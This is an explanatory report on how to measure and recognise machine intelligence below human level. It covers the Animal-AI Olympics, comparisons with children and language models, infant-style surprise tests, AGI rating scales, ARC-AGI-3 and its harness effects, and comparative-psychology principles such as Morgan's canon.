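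For the machine, Shor chose a 2019 program by Lee and colleagues. After seeing one example from each of five categories, it picked the right category 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have managed about 55% with five options. The bees' task was harder in some ways, since they saw the pictures from so far away that each had an effective resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

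Next came the computation. The program needed about 2 × 10⁷ operations for each picture. For the bee, Shor assumed a million neurons and a billion connections, with each neuron working much like a human one, and arrived at about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for the whole brain. About a third of the brain handles this sort of task, and Shor guessed that a choice takes five seconds:

4 × 10⁹ × 5 = 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per picture.

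By this estimate, the bee used 1,000 times as much computation as the program and did slightly worse. If the same ratio held for people, a transformative system would need only a thousandth of a human brain's computation. Using that figure in Cotra's model moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor didn't trust the result enough to move the date that far and suggested 2045.

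The comparison favours the program in several ways. Lee and colleagues built it to do one thing, whereas a bee's brain also has to control flight and navigate home. The bees learned from far fewer training tasks. A bee may also recognise the right picture but go somewhere else. Shah made some of these objections when the post appeared, and guessed that a transformative system would need about a twentieth of the human brain's computation rather than a thousandth. Another commenter pointed out that Shor had counted only the computation for using the program, not for training it, which takes most of the computation.

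Shor concluded that the exercise broadly supports brain-based forecasts, because a 1,000-fold error is not much larger than the uncertainty about brains. That standard is generous, since a method that can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 can't distinguish a mouse from a person on Moravec's scale.

By the more informative estimate, which covers the whole bee, a single H100 could do the work of more than 70,000 bee brains, so a lack of computing power is not what has stopped people from building an artificial bee. For animals, the hardware seems to have become available before anyone knew the right algorithm. Another commenter made a related complaint that Cotra's forecast assumes people will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware is available.

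### Risks of an animal-level machine

On its own, a machine with a rat's or a dog's abilities should be easier to manage than one that can write software and persuade people. People have kept dogs and horses for thousands of years without understanding their minds, using fences, training and laws that make owners pay for damage. The same methods would work on a robot that can't read instructions for opening a lock. It could still injure someone, and 10,000 copies would share any bad habit, but a person could usually see what it was doing and stop it.

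The danger comes from what people could do with the design. They could connect the machine to a language model, which can read written instructions, and the pair might be able to do things in the world that neither could do alone. They could also build a larger version. The chips already exist, so a company that read about a working rat-level machine could start training a larger one within weeks, and rules based on the original's abilities would not cover it.

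The builders would be the first to know whether that was likely, because they could train versions three, ten and thirty times as large and measure how much more each could learn. If Christiano is right, abilities would grow fairly steadily with size, which would give governments some warning. If Yudkowsky is right, several of the larger machines might seem only slightly more capable than a rat, and the next might be far more capable. A steady start would fit both views, so the builders would be wise to secure the design before they try the larger sizes, even if the first machine can only fetch things and find its way home.

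## What have tests taken from animal and infant research found?

Comparative psychologists, who study how different species think, have tested for more than a century whether animals use reasoning to fetch things and find their way. Watching an animal in the wild rarely settles the question. A squirrel that goes straight to a buried nut may remember the spot, smell the nut, or be digging where squirrels usually dig. Researchers use controlled tasks to rule out such explanations one at a time.

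Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) give three principles for designing a test of an animal's abilities in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The animal must already have the basic abilities the task takes for granted, such as moving around, telling colours apart and wanting the food. Success must also require the ability the experimenter wants to study. Finally, the experimenter must remove or control anything else that could lead to success, such as a trail of scent in a maze. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that researchers also commonly count only an animal's first attempt at a new set-up, because by the tenth attempt it may have learned a series of movements that happens to work.

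### Food behind a wall

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an animal has object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. From a raised platform, the animal watches a piece of food roll behind the left one of two walls. If it then goes to the left wall, it seems to have kept track of food it could no longer see. But it could have got there in other ways:

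- It may search behind every wall it finds. The platform prevents this if the animal can step down on either side but can't climb back up to try the other.
- It may prefer the left. If the experimenter varies the side, an animal with this habit will be right only half the time. An animal that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of being right eight times in a row.
- It may go to the last place where it saw the food, with no idea that the food is still there. Varying the side doesn't help, because that place is always beside the correct wall.

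Ruling out the last shortcut takes a different design, such as one that Crosby and colleagues describe from research on chicks only a few days old. The experimenter briefly hides an object that the chicks have imprinted on. There are two possible hiding places, and one is too small to conceal the object. If the last glimpse of the object favours neither place, a chick that chooses the larger one seems to know that the object still exists and wouldn't fit behind the smaller one.

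Or the chick may just like large screens. To check, the experimenter could repeat the test with an object that fits behind either screen. A chick that likes large screens will still choose the large one, but a chick that was reasoning about size will no longer have grounds to prefer it. Controls often rule out one explanation but raise another, so a convincing case usually takes several experiments.

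### The Animal-AI Olympics

Beyret and colleagues built Animal-AI so that machines could take tests like these. It simulates a fenced square arena. The agent is a ball that sees through a single camera and can turn and roll forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls serve as food, red areas of floor end the test, and the agent loses points as time passes. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes, and turn off the lights.

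A small experiment showed why machines need to be tested on unfamiliar problems. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on mazes of two by two cells, and it solved 99% of mazes of that kind. It solved only 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of mazes with scrambled walls and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained only in arenas with scattered walls, solved 64% of the two-by-two mazes and 39% of the circular ones. The first agent's maze training therefore gave it a large advantage in two-by-two mazes but almost none in circular ones.

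The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, had 300 tasks with three variants each, or 900 tests in all. The tests covered ten categories, including finding food, avoiding danger, remembering hidden objects and using tools. About 60 teams spent four months training agents. They could build any practice arenas they liked, but the tests stayed secret. During the competition, entrants saw only their scores in each category, according to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*.

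The organisers also wrote a very simple program for comparison, which did no learning. It added up the colours on the left and right of its view, then steered towards food and away from danger. Crosby and colleagues later sorted the tests into twelve kinds and reported the percentage that agents passed. The last column is the average for the entrants that beat the simple program overall.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Simple program | Best entrant | Average |
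|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Y-shaped maze | 69 | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detour round a barrier | 45 | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Maze with several arms | 54 | 7.4% | 51.9% | 30.5% |
| Working out where food must be | 27 | 0.0% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 30 | 32.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
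| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Comparing quantities | 90 | 41.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Unfamiliar colours and layouts | 90 | 26.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| Lights going out | 90 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

Different entrants did best on different types of test. A team called cso had the highest score in the Y-shaped mazes, with 61 of 69, according to the Animal-AI Olympics website, but a team called Trrrrr won overall. An agent that matched the best score on each type of test would have passed only about half of the 900 tests.

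The simple program, a useful control, passed 41% of the tests on comparing quantities, although it can't count. Two pieces of food usually fill more of the view than one, so steering towards the larger patch of colour is often enough. The better entrants averaged slightly less on these tests, so their scores are poor evidence that they had any sense of number. The program failed every test of object permanence, because hidden food gives it no colour to steer towards. Passing those tests is therefore better evidence of the ability being tested, but the best entrant passed only about a quarter of them.

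An agent can also score low for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The better entrants averaged ten percentage points below the simple program on support and gravity. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many didn't recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. An agent that doesn't recognise food on a ledge will fail the test even if it understands how ledges work.

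Crosby and colleagues also measured how evenly each entrant scored across the categories. Only the two highest-scoring entrants, Trrrrr and ironbar, scored fairly evenly for their overall level, so in this competition the most capable agents were also the broadest. Evenness across categories doesn't show how reliably an agent solves easy tasks before hard ones.

### Children in the same arena

In 2019 Beyret and colleagues wrote that people scored close to 100% on the tests. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this with children. They turned 40 of the tasks, four from each category, into an online game. Children aged six to ten watched a two-minute video, practised with the controls and then played at home. Of the 59 who finished, the researchers kept the 52 who had done well enough on the simplest tasks. They applied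 the same rule to the competition's agents, which left 30 agents.

The researchers scored each task as a share of the maximum points, which no one could quite reach because points decreased over time. The children averaged 0.61 and the machines 0.34. The best machine, ironbar, scored 0.49. Children and machines did about equally well at fetching food and making simple choices, but the children did significantly better in the other eight categories.

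The children's average score was below the average pass mark, however, and they did badly at tool use. At least six children solved each task, so none was impossible, but the tests were harder than they looked. Voudouris and colleagues describe similar surprises outside the arena. Children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten, although researchers had assumed that people found this simple. Even adults sometimes avoid a trap on top of a tube, where it can't catch anything, though they know that things don't fall upwards. Failing one of these tests therefore doesn't always mean that someone lacks the understanding it was designed to detect.

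The researchers also looked for signs that the machines used shortcuts. One task was simple navigation in an arena with strangely coloured walls, floor and ceiling. The machines' scores differed sharply from those on a similar task with ordinary colours, which shouldn't happen if an agent has learned to navigate regardless of colour.

Their other example is weaker. They compared two recoloured mazes with an ordinary one and found a significant difference for only one (p = 0.031, against 0.054 for the other). The two recoloured mazes differed from each other only in where the agent and the food started, so the researchers suspected another shortcut. But the two p-values are almost the same and fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so they are little evidence that the starting position mattered.

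Two features of the comparison helped the children. They had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions and the online display, and they played all 40 tasks in order from the easiest category to the hardest, so they could improve as they went. But the rule about simple tasks helped the machines, because it removed 24 agents that couldn't reliably fetch food in an open arena. The gap is too wide for these details to fully explain, but part of it may reflect how quickly children learn a new game rather than what they already knew about objects.

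### An agent with a world model

An agent that can predict what will happen next might do better when food is hidden or the lights go out. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested one such agent, Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model and uses it to learn how to act. The version they tested had 200 million parameters, and it had recently achieved the best results in the video game Minecraft.

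Researchers trained Dreamer-v3 for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, then tested it on all 900 variants. Although it had trained on a third of the tests and the 2019 entrants had seen none beforehand, it would have finished only 25th of 64. An updated hand-written program, which had the advantage of sensors that identified each object and measured its distance, would have come 27th.

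Another agent used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method of reinforcement learning. After the same training, it would have finished 61st, one place below a program that chose its movements at random. But Trrrrr, the winner in 2019, also used a version of PPO. Its developer trained it for 70 million steps, with sharper images and purpose-built practice arenas, and gave it a small reward for moving upwards so that it would look for ramps.

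The same basic algorithm appears at both ends of the table, so this can't be a ranking of algorithms. Beyret and colleagues warned in 2019 that the tests would compare an algorithm and its training together. Dreamer-v3's disappointing result therefore doesn't show that world models are useless for this kind of problem, and Voudouris and colleagues expected the result to improve with more practice and better lessons.

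A simpler experiment shows how much the training lessons matter. It copied the chamber psychologists use to teach animals to press a lever for food. The agent had to press a button and then collect the food that appeared. When PPO started from random places in the arena, it hadn't learned to press the button after two million steps of training. Dreamer-v3 did learn, and it did significantly better when it started right in front of the button and was moved further away in stages. Animal trainers use the same method, called shaping, but animals don't need millions of steps to learn.

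### Language models in the arena

These agents all started training with no knowledge of the world. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about walls, ramps and hidden objects, so they might be able to use that knowledge without any practice. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control of the ball. Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks from the children's study three times, for a total of 12 attempts per category.

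At each turn, the model received a picture from the ball's camera and a note of its remaining health. It replied with a short script that could use three kinds of command. "Go" moved the ball a given distance, "Turn" rotated it by a given angle, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and plan. The model could send up to 30 scripts per task.

The models solved some tasks in the first two categories, fetching food and choosing between rewards. They succeeded only occasionally in the others and scored close to zero in the later ones. They never did better than the ten best agents from 2019. The children did better in every category, although the ranges overlapped in four categories where the models scored very low. Mecattaf and colleagues also showed the models a worked example with pictures of the objects, but this made no notable difference in the three categories where they tested it.

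Twelve attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model passes 6 of 12, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 21% to 79%. Even that interval is too narrow here, because the attempts were four tasks repeated three times, with the models set to give nearly the same answer each time. The results are enough to show that the models were far from reliable, but not to rank them.

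The models were also at a serious disadvantage in how they controlled the ball. The children and the 2019 agents could adjust their course at every moment, while a model saw nothing until its script had finished, so a model that turned 180 degrees would never see food 90 degrees to its right. Mecattaf and colleagues report that the models often lined up almost correctly, just missed the food and then had to turn round.

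The instructions probably made this worse, because they told the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. Suppose the food is 15 units away and 10 degrees to the right. A model that follows the instruction can't correct its course with a single turn. If it goes straight ahead, it passes the centre of the food at a distance of

15 × sin 10° ≈ 2.6 units.

The ball is one unit wide, so it would miss any food less than about four units across. The model could turn too far and then partly back, but this would use two more of its 30 scripts. Steering may therefore have caused some of the failures, even if the model had located the food exactly.

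Much stronger models have since replaced all three. The results show what language models could do in 2024 with slow, coarse controls, but they don't establish how a 2026 model would do.

### Testing for surprise

Tests from infant research can avoid the problem of steering. Psychologists can't explain a task to a five-month-old, so they often measure how long the baby looks at something. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them.

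In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed babies a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the other, it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with that movement. The results of a control experiment, in which the box stood beside the screen and out of its way, supported the view that the babies had expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

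Researchers can run a similar test on a model that predicts video, treating its prediction error as surprise. They show it pairs of clips that are alike except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball vanishing behind a wall. The model is right if its error is higher for the impossible clip. A model with no understanding of objects will be right about half the time.

In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Machine Common Sense, a large AI programme based on infant research. One part aimed to build systems that learned from experience and matched what 18-month-old children know about objects, places and other people. The other aimed to build a system that answered common-sense questions after reading the web, which is much closer to what language models now do.

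Some of the programme's work tested expectations about behaviour as well as physics. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a baby or a model repeatedly sees a simple animated character move to one of two objects. The objects then swap places. If the character wants the object, it should follow it to the new place, but if it just has a habit of going to the old place, it should return there. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić et al., 2023) found that 11-month-olds expected the character to pursue the object. The neural networks tested did not reproduce what the infants knew.

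Early results for physics were no better. Mecattaf and colleagues describe GRASP, a test from 2024 that used simulated clips in which objects changed shape, disappeared behind a screen or lost their momentum. Language models that accept video did no better than chance at judging whether each scene was plausible. But a model can score 50% without guessing, because one that calls every clip plausible is right about all the possible events and wrong about all the impossible ones.

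Meta's video models did better in early 2025. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The model's prediction errors distinguished possible from impossible events well above chance on several properties, including object permanence. Even a version trained on one week of video beat chance. Models that predicted pixels and language models that accepted video were closer to chance. This is good evidence that a network can learn something about objects just by watching, if it predicts summaries rather than every detail.

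The success was limited, however. *IntPhys 2*, a benchmark that Meta released later in 2025, uses more complex and varied scenes. It tests whether models can detect when objects stop existing, change their properties, move discontinuously or pass through one another. Most models scored around 50%, which is chance, while people were nearly perfect.

The models may have learned regularities that hold in simple scenes rather than a general rule about objects. Or they may have lost track of the object in a cluttered picture, or forgotten it by the time it should have reappeared. Researchers would need to vary the clutter and the delay separately to tell which explanation is right. The models were worse than adults at noticing impossible events, but the comparison didn't include babies.

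### What a failure shows

In a hidden-food task, the agent has to see the scene, remember it, work out where the food is and steer there. One weak step can spoil the attempt, so a model that steers badly can get a low score even if it reasons perfectly.

Researchers can separate failures of reasoning from failures of steering by comparing two tasks that differ only in the reasoning they require. In one, the food is visible beside a wall. In the other, the food rolls behind the same wall, and the agent follows almost the same route to reach it. If a model passes the first task 80% of the time and the second 30%, steering can't explain the difference. If it passes them 35% and 30% of the time, the result is almost no evidence about object permanence, because the model usually fails to reach food even when it can see it.

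By this standard, the agents from 2019 give the clearer evidence. They matched the children at fetching visible food but fell well behind when they had to infer where it was. They could see and steer well enough for simple tasks, so the extra demands of the harder ones caused much of the gap. The language models were unreliable even with visible food, so their low scores on the harder tasks are difficult to interpret. The video models didn't have to steer, so their failures could come from visual perception, memory or understanding.

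A pass can also mislead, because the 900 tests have been public since the competition ended and a developer can now train an agent on all of them. Voudouris and colleagues describe another library of more than 12,000 tests of object permanence, which is useful for checking an agent under many conditions but could also be used for training. An agent trained in thousands of arenas with food behind walls may have learned which movements usually lead to the food after it disappears, and might then fail if the food rolled into a tunnel instead. Crosby and colleagues planned a new set of hidden tests for this reason.

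These studies also don't test animals. They compare machines with other machines or with people, and the evidence that animals can solve such problems comes from experiments with real mazes and real food. Nobody knows how a rat would score in the simulated arena, where it couldn't use its nose or whiskers. The arena also doesn't test everything a squirrel can do, because the agent is a ball that can't jump or grip. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) presents a version in which the agent has four legs with eight joints and must also cross rough ground, but it does not report how any agent performed.

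Beyret and colleagues write that nematode worms could solve some of the easiest tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest. A machine that failed every test of tool use could therefore still reason as well as a rat.

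## How would a milestone below human level be recognised?

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that reasons as well as a rat. It learns its way round a strange building, remembers where it found things and gets past obstacles it has never met, but it can't read, talk or do sums. The usual measures of AI progress would hardly register it, because they compare machines with human adults on tasks adults do.

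### Levels that start with people

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, is probably the best-known scale. It grades AI systems by how they compare with people, and grades narrow systems separately from general ones.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
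| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

An "emerging" general system must reach an unskilled person's level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and several other language models at this level. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that no system in use had reached the "competent" level when Morris and colleagues wrote.

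A system must at least match a person to be rated "Emerging", so a machine with a rat's general reasoning would be rated "No AI", the level that Morris and colleagues illustrate with calculator software. If the machine also had a rat's sense of smell, it might qualify as a superhuman narrow system for following scents, but its reasoning would still go ungraded.

The company proposed a more detailed successor in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give a system many hidden tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report the share of these adults that the system beats in each faculty.

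Because learning and memory have their own scores, a machine that learned well but couldn't read might show an uneven profile. But people and machines would get the same instructions, and a rat can't follow them. Percentiles also don't distinguish between machines that do worse than everyone in the sample. An artificial rat that learns a maze in ten attempts and a machine that never moves would both score zero if every adult did better.

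Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests cover learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition poorly. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build better tests. Learning and attention are among the things animals do best, so the existing tests would poorly measure an artificial rat's main strengths.

### Ten abilities and one score

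*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as at least matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test scores. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
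|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Most of the test items are in words, so a rat would score about zero on the test as it stands. If someone translated the items into mazes and food rewards, the rat might get full marks for linking things that occur together, worth 4%, and for working out an unstated rule from feedback, worth 1%. Birrell and Brown reported in 2000 that rats can do a version of the second task. The rats dug for food in bowls and had to notice when the clue to the food changed from the bowl's scent to the digging material.

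Even with a few more points for quick reactions, the rat would finish far behind GPT-4. Yet both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on those same two items. A total score can therefore rise from 27% to 57% without any progress on what a rat does well. A machine that improved only in those abilities would look like a failure.

The zero for storing memories means the models could not reliably carry new information from one occasion to another. The test items include naming a person met the day before and applying a new balance sheet format the user explained earlier in the week. Since this ability counts for only a tenth of the total, a system that retained nothing new after its training could still score 90%. The scores are from 2025, and later models would presumably do better on several abilities.

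Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. This is reasonable for an adult human, who can show intelligence in many other ways. But a squirrel shows much of its measurable intelligence in how it moves, such as when it chooses which branch will bear its weight.

### The claim that human level is already here

Others think machines have already passed the milestone that these scales are meant to detect. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, sets out the three tiers of evidence that they use:

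- Basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- Expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields.
- Revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues argue that the best models meet the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude almost all people. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, and that it doesn't require a human way of thinking.

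Several respondents question whether performance can support the conclusion. In the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin comments that a big enough look-up table could give a good answer to any typed question without being intelligent. The table would be far too large to build. If a question can be 1,000 characters long and each character can be any of 30, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible questions, while the visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that the size is irrelevant because his point is about what intelligence means. That is fair as philosophy, but size matters when testing a real machine, which can store answers only to problems its builders anticipated. Testers can therefore detect stored answers by inventing new problems.

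Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that good answers can come from very different processes. They cite a comparison in which people and language models judged whether news sources were reliable. The two often reached the same verdict, but comparing only the verdicts would have missed a difference in how they handled thin evidence. People tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers.

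Vannacci (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *AI and the human mind*: we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we can already explain what language models do by the fact that engineers trained them to predict text. By this reasoning no machine could ever qualify, not even a perfect artificial rat, because engineers will know the learning rule of any machine they build. Knowing how a system was trained also doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Evolution explains how brains came about, but neuroscientists still have to find out how a rat remembers a maze.

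Chen and colleagues' evidence is poorly suited to recognising a milestone below human level, because even its lowest tier requires literacy. They accept that minds can differ greatly from ours, but a squirrel would fail that tier.

They also dismiss the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true for chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. For an animal that keeps meeting new problems, the ability to learn quickly matters more than the skills it already has.

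### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet makes speed of learning the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over some range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula is

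intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two machines start with 10 units of prior knowledge each and reach the same skill on the same task, one after 40 units of experience and the other after 4,990. If intelligence is skill divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, the divisor is 50 for the first machine and 5,000 for the second. The first is therefore 100 times as intelligent on this task, although both would score the same on a test of the finished skill.

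This measure can detect rat-level intelligence in a machine. The tasks can be limited to those a rat can learn, which excludes reading and algebra, and a machine that learned them as quickly as a rat does would get the same score. The main difficulty is measuring prior knowledge, because nobody can put a number on how much a rat inherits or how much a language model has absorbed from the web.

Chollet's ARC puzzles get round this by requiring only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist. But a famous type of puzzle is hard to keep secret. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to a cell containing the number 3 as green. ARC represents 3 as green, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation concludes that the model had probably trained on a great deal of ARC data.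 Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and practise on them until the hidden ones are hardly new to it.

### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

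The designers checked that the games differed enough, treating two as too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. People can solve every game, usually within minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the number of actions enters the formula as an inverse square. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine gets roughly

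level score = (h / a)²,

up to a limit for matching the person. A machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. So when the foundation reported that the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026, this didn't have to mean that they failed 99% of the levels. They could have got the same score by solving everything very slowly.

A rat would have the same problem. If someone adapted the games for rats and a rat solved every one in ten times as many moves as a person, it would score 1%, hardly better than a machine that did nothing. Counting actions suits an animal-level test well, but h would have to be based on rats' performance.

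Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two results for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Crediting the model or the harness

The two results differ because of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it keeps from earlier turns and which tools it can use. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for models from all companies, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

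The formula may exaggerate the gap. A machine that solved every level but took 26% more actions than a person would score (1 / 1.26)², or about 63%. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have played nearly as well with the standard harness but wasted some moves, or it may have played many levels perfectly and failed others. The average doesn't distinguish between these quite different weaknesses.

The result rules out treating 99.9% as a property of the model alone. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), overstates this, since a harness can't play a game without a model. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes a similar confusion in a medical study that compared doctors with a language model supposedly working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt,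 whereas doctors who used the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes, so part of the model's advantage came from the researchers' work.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, because companies often don't reveal its parts and people use the whole system anyway. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures how well it searches.

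Whether help from a harness should count depends on what its designers put into it. A harness that summarises old turns on any task is like a notebook, which a general reasoner may use. One that includes instructions to look for a key and a door contains part of the answer. Testers can also run a much weaker model with OpenAI's harness. If that model also did well, the harness would deserve most of the credit, while a score near zero would mean that success depended on both the harness and the stronger model.

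Even the standard score covers only part of what a rat does. The rules let a model use any amount of computation between moves, and the games don't test whether a player remembers last month's games. *PotARCin* (2026) makes the related point that "skill acquisition" in the original ARC puzzles means working out a rule within one puzzle, not learning over a long period.

### An artificial animal beside a real one

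A more direct approach compares a machine with the animal it is supposed to match. Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed this in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). In their embodied Turing test, an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart. The test would differ by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers could begin with simple animals before moving on to rodents and primates, and could do most of the work in realistic simulations.

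This test doesn't require human-level ability, so an artificial rat could pass it. But "as skilfully as" could mean either that the machine can solve every problem the animal can, or that a judge can't tell the two apart, as in Turing's original test with a machine and a person. A robot rat on wheels could meet the first standard and still fail the second, because a judge could see immediately that it wasn't a real rat.

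A machine can also move just like a rat without reasoning like one. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviors* (2024), Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to control a simulated rat's body by imitating the recorded movements of real rats. The network's internal activity predicted activity in the real rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' movements did. The network is an impressive model of how a brain controls a body, but it was given movements to copy, so it didn't have to decide where to go or why.

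Dam-building and jumping are also partly inherited. Engineers could likewise program both in advance, and the machine would pass the test without being able to learn anything. To test general reasoning, researchers would have to use problems the species has never faced, such as a tree whose branches swap places overnight.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Comparative psychologists have long argued about how to interpret such results. Their most famous rule is Morgan's canon, which C. Lloyd Morgan set out in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under this rule, nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it.

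Morgan's own example was his terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. Over the next few weeks he made fewer useless movements, until he could open the gate at once. A visitor who saw him only then might have thought that he understood latches.

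The canon is harder to apply to machines because it isn't obvious which explanation is the lower one. If a dog opens a new gate on the first attempt, some understanding is a plausible explanation, because the dog is unlikely to have memorised a huge number of gates. A language model may well have read about that many, so for a machine, memory is often the first explanation to rule out.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned against the opposite mistake in *Morgan's Canon, meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). He calls it "anthropofabulation", which means measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of the human mind. Suppose a chimpanzee uses the direction of a rival's eyes to work out what the rival can see. A sceptic may say it has only learned a cue, as if people had a more direct way to know what others see. Buckner later argued that people judge neural networks with the same bias.

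The two warnings are compatible if testers apply the same controls to machines and animals. If a machine fails after testers change the colour of the walls, they should make the same change for the rats, some of which may fail too.

Third, Roitblat points out that nobody can deduce how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. "If it reasons, it will pass; it passed; so it reasons" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the system could have passed without reasoning.

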